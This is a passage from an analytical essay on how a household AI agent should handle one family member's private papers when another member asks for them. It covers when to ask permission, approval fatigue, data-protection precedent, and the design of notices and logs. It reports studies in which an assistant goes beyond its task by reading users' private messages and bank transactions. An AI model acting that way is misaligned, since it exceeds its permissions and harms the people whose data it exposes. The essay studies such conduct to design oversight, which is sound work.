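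Suppose $v = 4$, $L = 20$ and $p = 0.1$. Showing the item is worth $4 - 2 = 2$, and asking is worth $3.6 - c$. If $c = 1$, asking is worth 2.6 and the agent should ask. If $c = 2$, asking is worth 1.6 and the agent should show the item. The two options are equal when $c = 1.6$.

More generally, asking is better than showing when $c < p(L - v)$, and better than withholding when $c < (1-p)v$. Asking therefore makes sense when an objection is neither very unlikely nor very likely. With these values of $v$ and $L$ and $c = 1$, the agent should ask if the chance of an objection is between about 6 and 75 per cent. At $c = 2$ the range is 12.5 to 50 per cent, and when $c$ is above 3.2 the agent should never ask.

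With invented values for three of Ben's papers and an asking cost of 1, the model gives a different answer for each:

| Item | $v$ | $L$ | $p$ | Show | Ask | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip | 10 | 5 | 0.02 | 9.9 | 8.8 | Show |
| Own bank statement | 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 6.0 | Ask |
| Counselling invoice | 1 | 20 | 0.9 | −17.0 | −0.9 | Withhold |

The agent shouldn't ask about the invoice, because it adds little to the application and Ben would almost certainly refuse. The agent could ask about the amount alone, since the lender may need it and Ben is less likely to object.

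The model assumes that Ben always replies. In the original example, with asking at a cost of 1, if the agent treats silence as a refusal, asking is better than showing only if Ben replies in time in at least 83 per cent of cases. If the agent treats silence as consent, the threshold is 62.5 per cent.

The model also depends on correct tags, because a wrong tag can send the question to the wrong person or leave the agent with nobody to ask.

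The model also simplifies by subtracting Ben's loss from Ana's gain as if they were one person. A company that sells the agent to Ana may care more about her convenience than about Ben's privacy, and could set $L$ too low.

Finally, Ben may approve requests without reading them. Let $a$ be the share of unwelcome requests that he approves anyway. Each of these exposes an item he would have refused, so asking is worth:

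$$\text{ask} = (1-p)v + pa(v - L) - c$$

In the original example, with a cost of 1, this comes to $2.6 - 1.6a$. If Ben approves without scrutiny more than 37.5 per cent of the requests he would otherwise have refused, asking him is worse than not asking.

### How carefully people read permission requests

People who supervise agents can easily exceed that rate. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the programming agent approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people were careless.

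Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. If Ben read requests as carefully as the average tester, $a$ would be about 0.86 and asking would be worth 1.2 in the model, compared with 2 for showing.

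Ben would probably do better than that, because the testers had no code of their own at risk, while he would be reading about his own papers. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

People often disregard static security warnings because of "warning fatigue", according to earlier research cited in *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people respond to agents that mislead them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and some users had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Ben would have the same difficulty judging a request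 to "allow access to message 4471".

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the case of a family's papers. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, including reading the user's private messages and recent bank transactions. Among the 34 people who had to approve or deny every action, 12 let the assistant read the messages, and 12 let it read the transactions. Private messages usually contain other people's words, so about a third of these users said yes to a question much like "This seems to be Ben's. Open it?" when the task didn't require it.

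People also tend to agree to share data when they believe an agent needs it. Wu and colleagues asked 203 people to set permissions for an imagined future assistant. When participants wrongly thought a task required a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78.2 per cent of the time. Ana may likewise accept that a mortgage application needs every item her agent has found.

In all these studies, the question went to the person whose task it was. Ben might read more carefully because he has more to lose. But he gains little from most of Ana's tasks, so he might also start refusing by reflex, and Ana would then go without items that he doesn't mind sharing.

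### Asking less often

People say they want agents to ask. For cloud drives, Wu and colleagues' participants chose "yes, but ask me next time" in 54 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the type of task, and "always share" in only 18 to 28 per cent. A default that followed these answers literally would prompt people so often that they would stop reading the prompts.

Standing rules can reduce the number of prompts. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but five actions fell outside the four categories and ran without a prompt whatever the rules were, so the rules themselves saved only about two prompts per person.

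The rules also protected people less. Participants with rules blocked 39.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6 per cent for those who decided on every action. A third group, for whom a model filtered the prompts, blocked 53.9 per cent. Of the 35 people with rules, 19 let the assistant read private messages, 17 by approving a prompt and two through an "allow" rule. Yan recruited some of the group with rules later, without random assignment, and doesn't establish why its members approved so much. They may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk.

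A rule saves Ben effort only if the agent can apply it without asking him. He still gets every request if he chooses "ask me about health papers", but none if he chooses "never show my health papers to other members' agents". The second rule could be the default, with Ben free to relax it.

Software could also predict his answers. Wu and colleagues' model predicted 85.1 per cent of participants' decisions correctly, or 94.4 per cent when limited to high-confidence predictions. Without a record of the person's earlier choices, it was 66.9 per cent accurate. A mortgage would be a hard case, because only 32 to 44 per cent of participants allowed or refused everything within finance, shopping or travel, compared with about 85 per cent for entertainment and smart home devices. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which uses the same data, also finds that preferences vary too much between people and situations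 for a single default to fit everyone.

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) tested language models on permission requests from phone apps. Models that had information about a user's preferences matched that user's decision 70.42 per cent of the time, and the study recommends leaving uncertain decisions to the user. For Ben's papers, it would be safer for the agent to refuse a request based on a prediction than to disclose something based on one, because Ana can still ask for an item that was wrongly withheld, but a wrong disclosure can't be undone.

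If the agent batches its questions, Ben could get one list instead of 12 interruptions, with his bank statements at the top and his payslips grouped at the bottom. Anthropic's figures offer some indirect support for batching. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans they had to approve but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, though some probably rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, not because they had spotted a danger. An "approve all" button would bring back most of the problem.

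The agent could instead ask only about items above some level of sensitivity. In the model, it would ask when $p(L - v)$ exceeds $c$, so it would ask Ben about his bank statements but not his payslips. In August 2026 Anthropic made a similar design the default in Claude Code for many customers. An automatic check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. After a block, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. In the test with 1,053 people, the check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic announced in October that it would extend the design to most Claude apps, so Ana may soon see fewer prompts too.

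This check wouldn't necessarily help Ben, because it targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and opening a message in the family inbox is none of these. A threshold based on who is affected would suit a shared drive better. For example, one engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the automatic check supervise all his own coding, but reviews Claude's work himself when it affects other teams.

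Even with a threshold, one person in a busy team inbox could end up deciding for everyone, so Lee and Lee cap how many changes each approver may handle in a given period.

### A precedent in data protection law

Organisations in the UK and the EU already have to decide when other people's wishes should prevent a disclosure. Anyone may ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the same records often describe other people. The DPC (2025), Ireland's data protection regulator, gives the example of counselling notes that also contain information about the client's spouse.

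The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends three steps in the ICO's *Exemptions* (2025):

1. Check whether the organisation can answer without identifying anybody else, for example by deleting names.
2. If it can't, check whether the other person has consented.
3. If there is no consent, decide whether it is reasonable to disclose the information anyway.

An organisation may ask the other person for consent but doesn't have to. The ICO advises that asking may be inappropriate if it would reveal something about the requester, if the other person shouldn't know about the request, or if that person can't refuse freely, as with an employee. The same reasons count against messaging Ben when Ana is consulting a divorce solicitor.

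The organisation must take the other person's refusal into account, along with any duty of confidence and how much the information matters to the requester, but it may still disclose the information. Where there is a duty of confidence, as between a counsellor and a client, it is usually reasonable to withhold the information unless the other person consents. The organisation must still provide as much of the rest as it can and keep a record of its reasons. If confirming that it holds the information would reveal too much, it can decline to confirm or deny that it does. The standard closing sentence suggested earlier for Ana's agent would have a similar effect.

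EU guidance follows a similar path without making consent a separate step. *Balancing GDPR data access rights against the rights of others* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) test. The organisation checks whether disclosure would harm someone else's rights, weighs the interests on both sides and tries to reconcile them, for example through redaction. It decides whose right should prevail only if that fails. The organisation has to show an actual effect on somebody, so a general worry isn't enough. The EDPB's *Right of access* (2025), a summary of the guidelines, adds that other people's rights don't justify withholding everything.

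The DPC accepts that an identified risk of harm to a spouse or child can justify withholding a mixed record. According to Arthur Cox, the DPC published its advice after press reports that a housing charity feared abusers were using access requests to get details about their victims. A good default therefore has to account for the possibility that someone is requesting their own data to get another person's.

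The comparison with the household has limits. Organisations have staff who can weigh each case and normally a month to reply, while Ana expects an answer within minutes. The right of access is also limited to information about the person who asks, so it supports Ana's claim to the joint bank statement but not to Ben's counselling invoice.

Still, the principle that neither refusal nor silence settles every case works well for the family's papers:

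| Item | Does the agent ask Ben? | If he objects | If he doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bank statement | No | Ana still gets it | Not applicable |
| Ben's payslips | Only before sending them to the lender | Ana can see them, but the lender doesn't get them | The same |
| Ben's own bank statements | Yes | The agent withholds them | The agent withholds them and reminds him |
| Counselling invoice | No | The agent already withholds it | Not applicable |

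If a paper describes several people, the agent might need to get an answer from each of them and combine the answers using one of the voting rules described earlier.

When Ben doesn't reply about his bank statements, the agent can tell Ana that the application still needs them. This reveals nothing private, because a lender would want statements from both applicants. Ana can then ask Ben for them herself.

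## Does telling the affected member afterwards protect them?

An agent that shows Ana Ben's counselling invoice without asking him first can still notify him afterwards. Ana gets her answer without waiting, and Ben learns of a disclosure he would probably never have discovered himself. When a delegate uses Copilot on someone's mailbox, for example, the conversation stays in the delegate's own account.

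A notice can't undo the disclosure, but it lets Ben limit what happens next by asking Ana to delete the chat, stopping the invoice from being shared further or barring agents from it in future. The family might also learn from his complaint that the agent has been treating health bills as evidence of spending, which is a bad rule for everyone. Ana may hesitate to look if she knows that Ben will be told.

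### Deterring people from looking

Evidence from a hospital suggests that warning employees who open records without authority deters them from doing it again. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) covers 444 employees of a large academic medical centre who opened patients' electronic records without authority between January and July 2018. On the night of the access, 219 of them received an email saying that the centre had identified them as opening a record for no known work reason, and that this was a privacy violation. Four of them (2 per cent) did it again, compared with 90 (40 per cent) of the 225 who received no email.

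Those 90 people opened records without authority another 326 times, and in 313 cases the record belonged to the same patient as before. The centre forbids staff to open the records of relatives, colleagues and friends without written authorisation, so some of them may have been keeping track of someone they knew, although the study doesn't report how staff and patients were connected. If so, their behaviour was more like curiosity within a family than might be expected in a medical setting.

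However, the warning went to the person who looked, not to the patients, so the trial is evidence for sending a message to Ana rather than Ben. The centre also knew that every access was improper and could punish it, though it took no disciplinary action until the trial ended. Ana has broken no rule and didn't choose to open the invoice. A warning can change what a person decides to do next, but her agent would run the same search next week and find the same message unless somebody changed a setting.

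The study has weaknesses as an experiment too. Its title calls it nonrandomised, but its text describes random selection, and its registration entry in MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access* calls it a randomised trial. One sentence on its statistical methods is about Medicaid costs at different types of hospital, which are unrelated to the trial. The registration lists Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, as lead sponsor, and Protenus (2022) identifies Culbertson as its chief executive and co-founder. Slightly uneven groups could hardly explain a gap between 2 and 40 per cent, but someone without a commercial interest should repeat the trial.

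A much smaller study tested notices to the affected person. In *On the impact of real-time feedback on users' behaviour*, Jedrzejczyk, Price and colleagues (2010) gave a location-sharing app to 12 people in two groups, each centred on one family. In the last of three weeks, whenever someone looked up a member's location, that member got a text message naming the person who had looked. People looked each other up less often that week than in the first. One participant said of an earlier look-up she had made, "I wouldn't have done it if I knew the person knows".

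The fall in look-ups is weak evidence by itself, because the novelty may have worn off and the researchers introduced privacy settings in the same week. The interviews are more convincing. Participants described briefly debating with themselves before each look-up whether they had a good enough reason. One mother, however, said the notices made no difference to her, since they would only show her family that she cared.

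With an agent, that debate may never happen, because the agent opens the message before Ana knows it exists. The agent could warn her that opening another member's item will trigger a notice, but then she would have to decide about each one, which is the work she wanted to avoid. And if she opened the message herself, Ben would get no notice.

### Learning about it too late to object

Being told afterwards can feel worse than being asked first. In *Reflection or Action?* (Patil, Schlegel and colleagues, 2014), 35 people set rules for who could see their location and when. For the next 15 days, they received simulated requests on their phones from their relatives, friends, colleagues and acquaintances. One group approved or refused each request, while the other was told what the software had already decided under their rules.

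Among those who learned afterwards, 51 per cent of responses were objections to a disclosure that their rules had allowed. Those who made the decision themselves refused a request that their rules would have allowed only 10 per cent of the time. The gap was widest for the people closest to them:

| Who asked for the location | Told afterwards: objected | Asked first: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 70% | 7% |
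| Friends | 73% | 8% |
| Colleagues | 35% | 13% |
| Acquaintances | 29% | 10% |

The requests were hypothetical, many of the participants were students, and the researchers aren't sure why the two groups differed so much. The study also measured discomfort rather than harm. Still, it suggests that Ben might resent a notice about his wife's agent more than he would have resented a question from it, especially if there is nothing he can do.

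Patil and colleagues suggest that the software could either let people veto a disclosure before it happens or send them a summary after a cooling-off period. For the invoice, a delay might spare Ben a burst of anger at Ana, but it would also give the agent time to send the invoice to the lender. The veto therefore suits items about to leave the family, and the delayed summary suits items Ana has already seen.

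### Logs that people can check themselves

Several countries let people see who has consulted their records. Estonia's Data Tracker, on the state's web portal, shows citizens which public bodies have opened their data in government registers, when, and for what purpose. In Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, Maarja Kirss of the Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate calls it a "preventive mechanism". If a doctor looks up a neighbour out of curiosity, the neighbour can find the entry and complain. Penalties are typically no more than €100, so any deterrent effect has to come mainly from officials knowing that their access is recorded.

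The Inspectorate receives over 3,000 inquiries a year, more of them questions than complaints, but the inquiries cover every kind of data protection matter. Kirss doesn't say how many people open the tracker or how much misuse there was before and after it was introduced, so her view of its deterrent effect is an informed opinion.

There is better evidence that the tracker can expose a bad rule. In 2017, soon after the tracker went live, citizens could see queries they couldn't explain, such as one from a doctor they hadn't visited in some time. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* traced these to a feature that automatically displayed a patient's immediate relatives, with their ID codes, whenever a family doctor opened the patient's data. Many institutions were using the same broad query for services that didn't need relatives' data. The Inspectorate's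 spokeswoman said the institutions where the problem had come to light were already fixing it.

Ana's case is very similar, because she didn't set out to look at Ben's counselling, just as the doctors hadn't set out to look at anyone's relatives. A few curious citizens who check a log can expose a faulty rule for everyone, even if most people never open it. But the log protects Ben from a single disclosure only if he checks it himself.

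Logs can also fail to expose misuse. In 2025 Estonia's Chancellor of Justice announced that the country's Financial Intelligence Unit had checked about 2,000 bank statements without legal authority, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. The news came from the Chancellor, not from account holders reading a log. An audit of an Estonian social services database, available from NIK, Poland's state audit office, warned that the risk of misuse grows when nobody has arranged to analyse the logs and check the reasons for queries.

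A log's usefulness also depends on its contents. The Information System Authority's *Data tracker* explains that the owner of each database has to build its own connection to the Estonian tracker. The University of Tartu's *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, an outline for a research project, says the tracker may not show which details someone queried, why, or whether an employee or an automatic system did it. According to *How health data about you is shared*, from Norway's health portal Helsenorge, the portal's log gives the date, a name, the event, the type of data and the reason for access, with entries appearing after a week. The portal also tells patients whom to contact if they suspect snooping.

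*Nationwide citizen access to their health data* (Nøhr, Parv and colleagues, 2017) compares Denmark with Estonia and Australia, which both expect citizens to report anything suspicious. Danes can read their own logs, but the authorities also audit the logs twice a year and write to a patient when a clinician who isn't treating them has opened their record. The authorities find few abuses each year, which could mean that abuse is rare or that the audits miss it. Software for a family couldn't check for a treatment relationship, so it would need another sign of trouble, such as a health document turning up in a search about money.

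### What a notice should contain

Designing a notice means deciding what triggers it, who receives it, when it arrives, how much it reveals, and what the recipient can do in response.

How many notices people get depends largely on what triggers them. If the agent sent Ben a notice for every item it read, he would get 12 from Ana's mortgage request, or 252 a week if she made three such requests a day. One notice per request would cut this to 21 a week, and a notice only when the agent shows Ana something sensitive might leave one or two. A notice about reading alone could also alarm Ben needlessly, since the agent may have opened the invoice, found it irrelevant and never mentioned it to Ana. But the agent should always tell him when it sends something outside the family.

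The notice should usually go to the person described, who has the strongest claim to decide about the private details. In the family inbox, notifying the owner, Ana, would only tell her what her own agent had just shown her.

Whether the notice should name the requester is harder to decide. A question to Ben beforehand can leave out Ana's name because he can refuse. Once Ana has seen the invoice, talking to her is one of the few things Ben can still do, and without a name he might suspect Mia. The notices in Jedrzejczyk and colleagues' trial gave the requester's name and nothing else about them, which seems a sensible limit. Names can be contentious at work. Sweden's patient portal lists every professional who has opened a record, and *The Record is Our Work Tool!* notes that the portal project was accused of breaching the country's Work Environment Act, although it doesn't link the accusations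 to the list.

A bad notice about the invoice might arrive in the family inbox and read:

> Privacy alert: Ana's agent accessed "Oak Street Practice, counselling invoice" for the task "Gather everything for my mortgage application". No action is required.

This notice would reveal the counselling to Mia, and to Ana if she hadn't noticed it in her results. It includes Ana's exact instruction, which does no harm here but could in another case. The word "accessed" leaves Ben unsure whether Ana has seen the invoice or whether the lender has it, and the last sentence discourages him from finding out.

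A better notice would go to an account that only Ben opens:

> Ana's agent showed her the message you forwarded on 4 March. It hasn't gone to anyone outside the family. You can keep it away from agents in future, block them from sending it on, or report that it isn't yours.

Like the request for approval suggested earlier, it identifies the message only by date. The second sentence answers what is probably his most urgent question, and the agent should include that sentence only if its records confirm it.

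Ben's objection should take effect immediately, without Ana's approval and preferably without a message to her. In the location study, participants avoided the privacy settings partly because of how relatives would interpret their use. One explained, "If I had used privacy settings my mum would be upset". Ben might also hesitate to press "block" if it sent Ana an alert. She may still find out later, when her agent can't attach the invoice.

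### When notices cause harm

The most common harm of sending notices is that people stop reading them. Nortal's *Rahvastikuregister* reports about 887,000 person queries a day to Estonia's population register. In a country of roughly 1.4 million people, a notice for each query would mean about two for every three residents every day, from one register. Nearly all would concern routine business, so the notice about a doctor looking up a neighbour would be lost among them.

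People respond to notices when the content surprises them. Carnegie Mellon University reported that phone users reacted to messages about how much information their apps collected, which many hadn't realised. But Sadeh, one of the researchers, warned that the number of privacy choices would probably overwhelm even a diligent user. According to Campus Technology's *People are Shocked — Shocked! — When They Learn Just How Much Mobile Data* (2015), the full-screen messages annoyed some participants, and the researchers recommended letting people adjust the timing, frequency and format.

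A notice can also expose the requester. Suppose Mia wants to see a counsellor and asks her agent whether the family's insurance covers it. The agent finds Ben's invoice among the insurance papers and uses it to answer her. If the notice to Ben included her question, he would learn something she may not be ready to tell him. Leaving out the purpose helps, but he could still wonder why his daughter's agent had found that message. Three participants in the location study said they wouldn't want such notices in a real app, mainly because they would guess at the other person's motives and might guess wrong.

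A wrong contributor tag can misdirect the notice. If the invoice were tagged as Mia's, she would get a message about something "you forwarded on 4 March". She could report that it wasn't hers, but she could also look up that date in the family inbox and find her father's secret. If the tag named Ana, nobody would get a notice, and Ben might take the silence as proof that no agent had shown his invoice to anyone. For the scanned letters, the agent could add its notice to the list of scan times suggested earlier.

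Where one member controls another, a notice can endanger the requester just as a request for approval can. An abusive Ben could save a file called "custody advice" in the drive and wait for a notice that Ana's agent had opened it. The agent could reduce the risk by sending no notices about joint records and by showing Ana, before it starts a task, which members the task might alert. Neither measure would make the shared drive safe for her.

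### Immediate notices, digests and logs

The family could use a notice for each event as it happens, a weekly digest, or a log that members open when they want.

| | Immediate notice | Weekly digest | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Ben stop the invoice from going to the lender? | Possibly, if the agent waits | Probably not | Only if he happens to check |
| Interruptions | One per event | One a week | None |
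| What it reveals about Ana | Roughly when she was working | Less, if it leaves out times | Depends on the detail and any delay |
| Most likely failure | Ben stops reading them | It arrives too late | Nobody opens it |

No study has compared immediate notices, digests and logs for agents in shared files. The people Jedrzejczyk and colleagues consulted wanted both notices and a log, so that they could look up anything they had missed. That combination would work for the family if the agent sent immediate notices only for items leaving the household, put sensitive items it had shown to another member in the digest, and logged everything else.

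Ana's request would add 16 entries to the log for Ben's and Mia's items. Ben's next digest would mention the invoice and perhaps his bank statements. The agent would still need Ben's approval before sending his payslips and his own bank statements to the lender, and he would get an immediate notice once it had sent them.

Members should see only their own entries. If Ana could read Ben's entries, she would find a list of everything he considers sensitive. Someone who doesn't regularly use a team inbox should also review its log from time to time, because an employee who never opens the log won't notice a colleague's agent returning to the same sick note.

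Software could also detect that pattern. Jedrzejczyk and colleagues designed an alert for unusual behaviour, such as one person checking another's location 50 times in two days. In the hospital, 96 per cent of the unwarned employees' repeat visits were to the record they had opened first, so an alert for repeated visits to one person's papers could have caught most of them. With such a rule, Ben would not be notified when Ana's agent came across one of his papers by accident, unless it kept going back.
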